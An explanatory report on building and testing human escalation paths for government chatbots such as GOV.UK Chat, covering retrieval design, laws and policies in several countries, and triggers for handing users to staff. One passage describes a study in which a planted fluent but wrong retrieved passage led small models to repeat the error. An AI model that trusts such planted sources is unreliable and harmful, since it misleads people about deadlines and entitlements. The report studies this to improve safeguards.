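# Human escalation paths in government chatbots: design and testing before public launch

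## What is a human escalation path in a government chatbot?

A human escalation path is the route a question takes from a government chatbot to a person who can answer it, correct it or act on it. The path includes the staff, their opening hours, the records they can open and what happens when nobody is available, as well as any button marked "talk to someone". The subject has become pressing as governments open chatbots to whole populations. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, announced that the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) had opened GOV.UK Chat to everyone who uses its phone app.

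In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman in England has received a letter refusing her Carer's Allowance. She has until tomorrow to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration that has a one-month time limit. Two weeks ago she asked the department for a written statement of its reasons, but she has not received it. She asks a chatbot whether she must still request the reconsideration by tomorrow.

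The government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, as it stood in May 2024, contains enough for a correct general answer. The limit is usually one month from the date on the decision letter, and a person who asks for a written statement of reasons has 14 days from the date on that statement. She could easily take this to mean that she can wait, but whether she can depends on details in her file that no public page contains. Under the DWP's staff guidance, *Mandatory Reconsiderations*, the extra 14 days depend on when she asked for the statement and when the department provided it. Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision* warns that the department may also refuse to send a statement because the decision letter already gave the reasons, in which case the deadline does not move.

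If she missed the deadline, she could still apply late, but she would need a good reason for the delay and the DWP could refuse. If she applied within 13 months, she could usually still go to a tribunal after a refusal. Citizens Advice recommends that people this close to the deadline phone first and confirm in writing afterwards. A member of staff who takes that call can accept the request today, so it would no longer matter whether the deadline had moved.

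A real answer can have a milder form of the same problem. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes asking GOV.UK Chat whether a person starts to pay tax on earnings of £12,570 a year. The answer was no, which is correct because tax applies only to earnings above that amount. Which? thought it could still mislead someone trying to work out when deductions begin.

### Where the answers come from

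Older government chatbots follow a script of replies that people write in advance. The UK guidance *Using chatbots and webchat tools* (2020) describes some that offer a menu, some that look for keywords, and more advanced ones that sort a typed question into an "intent", or category of request. The Government of Canada warned its web teams in 2022 that they would have to design "every single intent, and every potential spelling mistake", and that existing web pages would not turn into a chatbot automatically.

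A large language model doesn't need anyone to write its replies beforehand. It composes each reply a piece at a time, choosing words by probability from options it classes as plausible, according to *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*. The drawback is hallucination, which Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines as incorrect information presented as fact.

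A language model's failures can be harder for users to notice than a scripted chatbot's. When a scripted chatbot finds no match, it tends to ask the user to rephrase, perhaps repeatedly, until the user can see that it isn't working. A language model can write a fluent answer even when it has failed to help, so the user may see no reason to ask for a person.

To reduce the risk, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches official pages relevant to each question and the model answers from them. GDS's record *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025) and its later engineering account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), describe the process. GDS first removes documents likely to hold personal data, splits the remaining pages into sections at their headings, and converts each section into numbers that represent its meaning. In October 2025, about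 100,000 pages yielded roughly 700,000 sections. When a question arrives, a language model sorts it by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or something the guidance can answer. For the last type, a search finds the sections closest in meaning, a ranking step favours current and relevant ones, and the model writes an answer, instructed to use only that material. After another model checks the draft, the user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

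Retrieval helps a lot with questions whose answer is on a page, and the Government of Canada (2026) now expects most of its teams to rely on AI Answers, a planned service that answers from information already on government websites. But retrieval cannot supply a fact that nobody has published. GDS accepts this, and prefers a partial answer that admits the limit, or no answer, to a misleading one. GOV.UK Chat also rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, an email address or a card number, which is sensible protection for privacy and suits a tool that explains guidance and does not open anyone's file. The Carer's Allowance claimant can therefore get the rule from it but will have to get her own date somewhere else.

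### Four arrangements called "human in the loop"

Officials and suppliers often respond to worries about chatbots by promising a "human in the loop". The phrase can refer to at least four arrangements, which fix different problems.

In a handover, an adviser takes over the conversation while the user is still there. The adviser can ask whether the statement of reasons ever arrived, open the file and accept the request for reconsideration. A handover doesn't help a user who believed a wrong answer and closed the app. The software may also fail to notice that it is in difficulty. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, considers reliable handover in unusual situations a myth because most systems cannot accurately judge their own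 limits. The EDPS was writing about systems that make decisions, but a chatbot that confidently answers the wrong question has the same problem.

A person can also step in earlier, by reviewing each answer before it is shown. Caddy, an assistant that the UK government's Incubator for AI developed with the charity Citizens Advice, uses this kind of review. A client talks to an adviser, who puts a question to Caddy. The software drafts a reply from trusted sources, and a supervisor checks it. The adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. *Introducing Caddy* calls this check "human in the loop". The reviewer can stop a false statement before it does harm, but cannot easily spot a fact missing from the question, since a draft about the one-month limit looks fine to anyone who hasn't heard about the statement of reasons. Caddy has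 some protection here because, as SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) stresses, clients always speak with advisers, who can ask for missing facts. A public chatbot with a hidden reviewer would lack that protection, and its users would have to wait for every reply.

People review flagged logs after the user has left. GDS runs automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for people to examine, and it keeps questions and answers for 12 months. A reviewer who finds a bad answer about deadlines can get the guidance or the software changed, which helps later claimants but probably does nothing for one who has already missed her deadline. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat stores its data separately from the identities in One Login, the government's sign-in system, so there may be no way to contact her. Reviewers who open only flagged conversations will also miss any failures the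 monitoring didn't flag.

An appeal challenges the official decision. The claimant asks the DWP to reconsider, and if she still disagrees, she can go to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which is independent of government and where a judge hears both sides. This route can overturn the refusal of her benefit, which checking the chatbot's answers cannot do. But it is slow, and Citizens Advice notes that the DWP has no time limit for its reconsideration. An appeal also doesn't correct the chatbot's answer. In the appeals entry of its public record, GDS states that GOV.UK Chat neither makes decisions nor assists them. That is a fair description of the tool, but it leaves out that a misleading answer about the deadline can make the appeal itself harder to get.

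GDS's record also has an entry headed "Human review", in which the reviewer is the user, whom GDS encourages to check the linked pages. Checking them will catch some errors, but it won't tell the claimant what is in her file.

### The parts of the path, in order

Of the four arrangements, only the handover connects the claimant with a person before her deadline passes. In her case, this would require the following.

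1. The trigger is the condition that makes the chatbot escalate. It might be a request for a person or a sign of danger. Here it could be the mention of a deadline that falls tomorrow.
2. A message to the user explains what will happen next and how long it is likely to take. She also needs to hear what to do if she can't wait, which is to ring the number on her decision letter.
3. The transfer moves the conversation to the advice desk. If the transcript goes with it she need not explain everything again.
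4. The queue is where she waits, and its length depends on how many advisers are working and when. The One Login support page, *Contact GOV.UK One Login*, offers a digital assistant at all hours and live chat with staff from 8am to 8pm, Monday to Friday. A user who needs a person at nine on a Friday evening is in a queue with nobody at the other end until Monday, unless the service has planned a fallback.
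5. A person with authority picks up the case. An adviser who can see only the public guidance can only repeat it.
6. Resolution means that the DWP has her request, or that she has a definite answer about her own deadline. The end of the chat is not enough.
7. The record keeps what she asked, why the chatbot escalated, and what the adviser did. MITRE's *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* advises teams to collect information about each transfer so that they can learn from it.

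Authority is probably the easiest of these to fake. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks, about automated decisions generally, whether having a human present creates accountability or is largely symbolic, with little power to correct anything. The EDPS, as summarized in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), says the people overseeing a system must be able to override it, have all the information they need to evaluate it, and be free to act without fear of repercussions. At an advice desk, this means the adviser can open the claimant's file, contradict the chatbot, and register the claimant's request or reach someone who will.

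### Handover and signposting

Many chatbots offer "human support" in the form of signposting, which means giving the user a phone number, a link or a form. The conversation isn't transferred, so the user has to start a new one elsewhere. In a handover, the service makes the next contact.

Signposting is much cheaper to build and is enough for many questions. A claimant with three weeks left can ring the DWP on a day that suits her. Signposting can also meet the basic rule in the UK guidance *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* that people using an AI chatbot must know how to contact a human. It works badly for someone who is short of time, arrives after the phone line has closed, or finds the phone difficult, as Citizens Advice notes some people with anxiety or depression do. The chatbot also can't detect whether the call took place unless someone links it to the phone line.

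Current public chatbots tend to signpost. America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026, directs users to where services are located, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. In December 2025 the Government Digital Service (GDS) was still exploring how GOV.UK Chat might hand users over to departments' customer support. People signpost too. In the comments under the GDS announcement, a reader wrote that he needed an adviser from HMRC, the tax authority, to help him reset an access code. The GDS communications team sent him a link to HMRC's contact page, so he had to start again even though he had reached a person.

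### An invented benefits assistant

Published figures on escalation are scarce, so every calculation in the later sections uses the same imaginary benefits assistant. It handles 2,000 conversations each working day, 60 of which need a person, and the advice desk behind it is open for ten hours. These invented numbers can show how a change in one part of the path affects another, but not what a real benefits office should expect.

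The 60 conversations that should reach a person make up 3 percent of the day's 2,000. If the chatbot escalated exactly those, and all of them arrived while the desk was open, the advisers would receive an average of six an hour. A missed escalation is one of the 60 that never reaches a person, and an unnecessary escalation is one of the other 1,940 that does, although the chatbot could have handled it safely. Managers often also watch the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. That rate would be 97 percent if the chatbot escalated the right 60 conversations, but also if it escalated 60 of the wrong ones.

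A public service would probably hesitate to have staff approve every answer in advance because of the time it would take. If each conversation in the same example contained one answer and a reviewer needed two minutes to check it, the checking would take 4,000 minutes a day, or about 67 hours. That would keep between six and seven people busy for the whole ten hours. Handover requires staff time in far fewer conversations, but only if something picks out the right ones. The figure of 60 is an assumption in this invented example. A real team would have to estimate the number by having people read a sample of conversations, including ones that the chatbot never escalated.

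## What do laws and government standards require?

The invented benefits assistant would probably still comply with the main laws on AI and automated decisions even if it never passed any of its 60 difficult conversations to an adviser. Those laws give people the strongest rights to a human when a decision is made about them, such as the refusal of a benefit, and a chatbot that only explains the rules doesn't decide anything. It has the lighter duty of making sure people know that they are talking to a machine and, under some government guidance, how to reach a person.

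The DWP's letter refusing the claimant Carer's Allowance is a decision, which she can challenge. The chatbot's reply about her deadline counts as information, even though it could cause her to miss the deadline for challenging the letter.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers public bodies as well as companies. It puts duties on "providers", who develop a system and release it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use it. An agency that builds its own chatbot is probably both.

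Article 50 applies to almost every public chatbot. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although the EU agreed to delay other obligations. Article 50 does not give users a right to reach a human, so an agency could label its chatbot clearly, leave a user stuck with no way to reach a person, and still comply.

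Articles 14 and 26 require much more, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. In benefits, this class covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw it. A chatbot that explains Carer's Allowance doesn't do this, but one that used a claimant's earnings and hours of care to work out for the authority whether she qualified would probably be covered.

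For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements would also suit advice desk staff, but the overseer's job is to monitor the system for the agency, and neither article gives users a right to contact them.

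The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, also postponed both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date did not change.

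High-risk systems already in service when the rules start generally have to comply only after a significant change to their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduced an eligibility tool this autumn and made no significant change to its design could therefore run it for nearly four years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. The Omnibus also relaxed the rule on staff knowledge, so agencies must now take measures to support AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

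The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, comes closer to giving people a right to a human. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits authority would more often rely on a law, and Article 22 leaves it to that law to set out suitable safeguards.

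In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read the word "decision" broadly, holding that an automated credit score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An eligibility score that officials nearly always follow might count for the same reason. This reasoning is harder to extend to a chatbot's general answer about deadlines, because only the user relies on it.

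### The United Kingdom

The UK used to have almost the same rule, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely prohibiting significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Parliament replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which inserted new Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

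The safeguards apply only when an organisation has made a decision about a person that has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, is based at least partly on her personal data, and had no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must then tell her about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Health data and other sensitive categories, which matter a great deal in disability benefits, get more protection. Software may decide alone on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

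Parliament left the definition of "meaningful" fairly open. Anyone applying the term must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, and ministers can make regulations to settle particular kinds of case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, began consulting on updated guidance in March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be timely, competent and more than token. It also warns that duties of review can come from wider data protection law or other public-sector rules, so agencies may have them even when the articles on automated decisions don't apply.

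GOV.UK Chat's answer to the claimant falls fairly clearly outside these rules, because the tool makes no decision about her and has no access to her file. If the DWP connected a chatbot to its case system, the chatbot could tell her that her request was late and close the case without any official looking at it. That would probably be a significant decision, and she would have a legal right to get a person involved, even though the conversation might look much the same on her phone.

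The guidance for officials deals with chatbots more directly. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025) asks departments for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Principle 4 acknowledges that nobody can review a chatbot's answers in real time, so it calls instead for full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report problems and prompt a human review.

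That is a sensible way to avoid checking every answer, but it doesn't justify omitting a handover, which takes far less staff time. The principle also sets no time limit for the review. A department could arguably comply by offering a "report a problem" button and reading the reports every Friday, which wouldn't help someone whose deadline is tomorrow. Principle 10 calls for documented "escalation processes", but these are for raising risks inside the department, for example with a review board. The separate UK guidance on AI in services is more useful to claimants because it requires that chatbot users know how to contact a human.

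### The United States

Federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, was still using M-25-21 on 27 August 2026, when it applied the memorandum's tests to recruitment.

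The memorandum's stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. Examples include effects on someone's civil rights, health, safety or access to government programmes and services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency examines. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by AI-enabled decisions must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal.

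OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and agencies must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But the rules leave agencies a good deal of discretion. They must offer appeals "when appropriate" and a fail-safe "when practicable", and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies running exempt pilots should still let people opt in and out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable.

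The memorandum may not cover older scripted chatbots at all, because its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. This exclusion is a little odd from a user's point of view, because a menu that offers no way to reach a person can leave her just as stuck as a language model can.

Whether a language-model chatbot is high-impact AI depends largely on whose decisions count. The definition refers only to "decisions or actions", but a footnote and the introduction to the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses both refer to decisions or actions by an agency. On that reading, a claimant's decision to wait because of a chatbot's answer doesn't make the chatbot high-impact. A site such as America.gov would probably not be high-impact as long as it only directs people to services.

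OPM's August memo shows how an agency's use of AI could become high-impact. According to MeriTalk, having a human reviewer doesn't automatically lower the risk class. OPM generally doesn't treat AI output as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning before adopting it. If officials merely ratify the output, the use is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) emphasises the more permissive point that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably avoid the extra scrutiny. The memo is about hiring, but the same test would suit an advice desk, where an adviser who acts on a chatbot's summary of a case without opening the file is in effect ratifying the output.

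### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It binds most federal departments when they use software to make an administrative decision about a client, or to help an official make one. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The software may decide without an official's direct involvement at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision. The department must also tell clients how to challenge the outcome.

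The directive applies to systems in production, not those in a test environment. It also seems to exclude a service like the planned AI Answers, as long as the service only repeats what is already on government websites.

Australia comes closest to closing this gap. The second version of its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025, with some duties phased in later. One ground for requiring an impact assessment under the policy is that members of the public may deal directly with the AI without human review, which describes most public chatbots. The agency then has to assess the risks and name someone accountable for the system, even if the chatbot only gives information and plays no part in administrative decisions. The policy still doesn't require the agency to offer a handover to a person.

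### Does a chatbot that only informs need an appeal?

The UK government's clearest statement on human review is in the transparency record that GDS published for its own chatbot in October 2025. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, users are responsible for reviewing the chatbot's answers, and there is nothing to appeal because the tool only summarises guidance. The record also describes the tool as "a first step" that does not replace official advice.

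There is a good argument for this reading. An appeal needs a decision to overturn, and a judge can't do much with a sentence about the one-month limit. The claimant needs someone to correct it and accept her request. The DWP's refusal still has its own appeal route, whatever the chatbot wrote. Governments also publish thousands of web pages without offering hearings on their contents. If every chatbot answer carried the same duties as an official decision, agencies would probably offer fewer answers, and more people would wait on the phone.

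But people act on information. If the claimant misses her deadline, she might give the chatbot's answer as her reason, though she would have to show what it wrote. GDS may be unable to tell which conversation was hers, so she would need a screenshot. The appeals entry doesn't help her, because the record shows nothing that could be appealed.

The comparison with a web page is also weaker than it looks. Everyone who opens the page sees the same words, so one reader can spot a mistake and have it fixed for all of them, whereas a language model writes each reply for one person, and perhaps nobody else ever reads it. DSIT advertises the tool as giving "quick, personalised answers" and guidance tailored to users' circumstances. That is a reasonable promise, but it makes it hard to fault users for treating the answer as advice about their own case.

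In the same record, GDS lists inaccurate answers as a risk and describes tests of accuracy and completeness, a warning when people first open the tool and a reminder to check each answer. These measures should reduce the number of people who are misled, but they don't help anyone who has already been misled.

So GDS is probably right about the law, because there is no decision here to appeal. The service may still need an escalation path, since people can be harmed by relying on a wrong answer even when the chatbot makes no decision. The record also described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The tool is now open to everyone who has the app, so even a low rate of harmful errors could affect a lot of people.

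### Who answers for a wrong statement?

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from the private sector. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. In fact, the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and a page linked from the chatbot's reply gave the correct rule. He applied after his flight, and the airline refused.

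Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and the customer had reasonably relied on that information. It awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

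Despite the link, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. If a court took the same view of a public service, encouraging users to read the source pages would be a weak defence.

But a court might well not follow the tribunal's decision, which doesn't bind other courts and rested on the relationship between a business and its customer. The claimant has bought nothing from GDS. She could lose the chance to make a timely challenge, which might have failed anyway, and that loss is much harder to price than an air fare.

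American public law can be much harsher. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy worker asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an outdated rule, and by relying on it he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because money can leave the Treasury only as a statute authorises, whatever an official has told someone. The case did not involve a chatbot, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to a chatbot's bad advice.

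In England, the courts can sometimes hold a public body to what it has told someone, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. But the statement must be clear and unqualified, and GOV.UK Chat warns users that it may be inaccurate. A user who was misled could still complain to the government and ask for compensation, but that process is slow and does not give them a right to payment.

She also needs to know whom to complain to. DSIT names GDS's Director of Products and Services as the senior official responsible for the tool, and records that Anthropic, which makes the underlying language model, gave advice and engineering support. The DWP runs the benefit and controls the deadline. A claimant shouldn't have to work this out, so the service team should settle before launch who will accept a complaint about a wrong answer, and whether the DWP will treat such an answer as a good reason for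 a late request.

### Binding duties, government policy and advice

The table sorts the rules by how binding they are. Laws bind the agency from outside, and people can often enforce them through a regulator or a court. Government policy binds departments internally, while advice leaves them more discretion, even when it is firmly worded.

| Force | Rule | What triggers it | Human involvement | Date |
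|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that deals directly with people | None; people must know it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Binding law | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, such as judging eligibility for benefits | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2030 at the latest for older public-authority systems |
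| Binding law | EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention on request, or safeguards in the authorising law | May 2018 |
| Binding law | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions using personal data without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention and a way to contest the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| Government policy | US memorandum M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Oversight, timely human review and appeal, with exceptions | Issued April 2025; practices documented by April 2026 |
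| Government policy | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software that makes or supports administrative decisions | A person makes the final decision at the upper two impact levels | April 2019 |
| Government policy | Australia's policy on responsible use of AI | Several grounds, including direct public use without human review | An accountable owner and an impact assessment; no handover required | December 2025, with later phases |
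| Advice | UK AI Playbook, Principle 4 | Government use of AI, with specific advice on chatbots | Testing, live checks and a way for users to prompt human review | February 2025 |
| Advice | UK guidance on AI in services | Public services that use an AI chatbot | Users must know how to contact a human | Current guidance |

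## When should the chatbot pass a question to a person?

Even a team that follows every rule in that table must decide for itself when its chatbot should stop answering and bring in a person. Seven triggers cover most cases: an explicit request, a need for personal records, a question outside the chatbot's scope, weak or conflicting sources, repeated failure, high stakes, and distress or danger. Some of these suit a fixed rule, written in ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Others depend on what the user means, which a language model can judge more flexibly but less predictably.

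The team must also agree on what counts as escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs, contains a strict test for customer service. A reply passes if it transfers the user to a live agent, opens a ticket for a specialist, says a person will contact the user, or gives a link that it describes as an immediate live chat. It fails if it declines, asks a question or gives out a phone number.

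### Requests, records and scope

The simplest trigger for a handover is an explicit request, such as "can I talk to a person?" This should be a fixed rule, with a button that is always visible and a list of common phrases, because *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* already requires that users know how to reach a human. The rule typically fails when a request is worded unexpectedly. "Who do I ring about this?" may match no phrase on the list, so the chatbot treats it as another question to answer. A model can catch many of these requests, but it should only be able to add to those the rule finds. If it could also reject requests, users could no longer rely on the button to reach a person.

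Questions that need personal records are harder to detect. The chatbot's usual mistake is to answer a general question instead of the personal one, for example by telling the Carer's Allowance claimant only that people have one month. A rule that looked for the word "my" would escalate far too many questions, since "when can I take my State Pension?" has a public answer. So a model has to judge whether two people who typed the same words would need different answers.

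A fixed rule can help when people type a phone number or an email address, because they are often trying to get someone to look at their case. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions containing these details. In a service with advisers, the rejection message would be a good place to offer an adviser.

A model can usually recognise the subject of a question outside the chatbot's scope, and the chatbot can then use a fixed list to find where that subject belongs. These questions should not all be treated alike. Which? gives the example of asking GOV.UK Chat who will win the World Cup, which needs only a polite refusal. A question about council tax may also be outside the scope of a benefits chatbot, but the person asking has a real problem and needs to reach the council.

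### Weak sources and repeated failure

A chatbot that retrieves official pages can fail when the pages it finds don't contain the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of someone asking how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing, which the text didn't support.

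A chatbot is more likely to give a wrong answer when it retrieves a misleading source than when its sources lack the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small language models on the same questions with different retrieved passages, after telling them they could decline to answer. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time. When the researchers included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, the rate rose to between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The percentages probably don't carry over to GOV.UK Chat, because the models tested had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and the ones behind GOV.UK Chat are far larger. But an outdated page about a benefit is also a fluent passage that supports a wrong answer.

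A fixed rule can escalate or decline when the search finds nothing close to the question. It won't catch an outdated page that matches the question well, so a model has to compare the sources. Some disagreements between sources don't need a person. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) argues that the right response depends on the type of conflict. In its example, sources give different totals for the number of people who have visited the International Space Station because some are older, and a good answer says which figure is current. But if two current pages give different deadlines for the same benefit, the chatbot can't settle which is right, so someone in the department has to.

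A counter is a good way to detect repeated failure. The UK guidance *Using chatbots and webchat tools* warned in 2020 that users can get stuck in a "conversation loop" and recommended transferring them to a real person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that divides the work sensibly. It uses signals from the model to propose a handoff, while ordinary code counts earlier clarifications and requests for a person and decides whether to go ahead. The count resets when the subject changes, which is a likely point of failure because the system may mistake a rephrased question for a new one. A counter of "I don't understand" replies also misses answers that are fluent but wrong.

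### High consequence, distress and danger

A chatbot should pass a question to a person more readily when a mistake would be expensive. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports a test by Dan Neidle, founder of Tax Policy Associates. He asked GOV.UK Chat whether a £1,000 rise on earnings of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It told him that he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact, the limit is £100,000, and parents who exceed it lose the whole entitlement.

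Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* points out that the limit applies to "adjusted net income" above £100,000, not salary. Neidle's rise would have taken him exactly to the limit, so "still eligible" might have been right by luck, but a little other taxable income would have made it wrong. This trigger typically fails in cases like this, where nothing in the question looks alarming. Policy staff know where the cliff edges and short deadlines are, and they should list them as fixed rules. A model can then recognise a listed subject in ordinary language, such as "they want it back by Friday".

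The service should accept many false alarms when checking messages for signs of distress or danger. If a user writes that her payment has stopped and she can't see the point of going on, the chatbot should pass her to a person, not just explain how to report a missing payment. A keyword rule may flag "this form is killing me" and miss a less explicit message that mentions no method or plan. The service should therefore use both a fixed keyword list and a model to check messages, and escalate if either flags one. The chatbot's reply should also give emergency contacts straight away, in case the advice desk is closed. CAST's *Live chat and chatbot services*, guidance for charities, raises the question of whether the chatbot can notify the organisation of a safeguarding concern, which any benefits agency should also be able to answer.

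Users are more often frustrated than in danger, and a field experiment provides some evidence on frustration. Alibaba ran the experiment on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent on standardised problems, while 345 others worked without it. The agent handled 11,069 chats, and a person took over in 65% of them, even though Alibaba had selected these chats as suitable for AI.

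The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled throughout. In the table, "customers returning" means those who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Ratings were out of five.

| Reason for takeover | Chats | Duration | Customers returning | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
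| Software detected frustration or doubt | 954 | 40.8% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat, and workers who took over after an alert sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention works better. They are probably right, but the study randomly assigned only which workers had the AI. Customers with the most hopeless problems may have been both angrier and harder to help. Still, anger is a late signal for escalation, and the scope, records and failure triggers would often pass the same conversation to a person sooner.

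### How GOV.UK Chat chooses a response

GOV.UK Chat combines fixed rules with a model's judgement, although it cannot yet hand questions to a person. Pattern checks reject common types of personal data before the question reaches a model. A safety check blocks inappropriate questions. The question router then selects the type of reply.

The router uses a technique called tool calling, in which developers give a language model a set of named actions and the model picks one. Here the actions are response strategies, and the model picks one based on the user's intent. The Government Digital Service explains that the model doesn't follow a fixed decision path, but it can only choose from predefined strategies. It handles unusual phrasing better than a keyword menu does. The model can still pick the wrong strategy, so the team keeps sample questions labelled with the correct route.

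None of the router's current strategies sends the conversation to an adviser. Even if the router correctly identified that the Carer's Allowance claimant needs someone with access to her file, it could not transfer her. Adding that option to the router would probably be easy compared with staffing it.

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes changes to the chatbot's responses after a website pilot in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The chatbot couldn't confidently answer some questions because of how users phrased them, and in some cases it gave no answer at all. The team therefore let it ask a clarifying question when the user's question was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

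That leaves about one in eight without an answer. GDS published no earlier rate beside the 88%, so it's unclear how much the clarifying questions helped. The 88% also doesn't measure whether people who needed an adviser got one. The childcare reply would have counted as an answer, and some of the unanswered questions may have needed only different wording.

### When is another reply better than a person?

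Asking the user is better than passing the question to a person when the user has the missing fact. To answer Neidle's question, the chatbot needed to ask something like "what do you expect your adjusted net income to be this year?", with a line explaining the term. An adviser would have had to ask the same thing. The Carer's Allowance claimant can't know when the department provided her statement of reasons, because it hasn't reached her, so asking her doesn't help.

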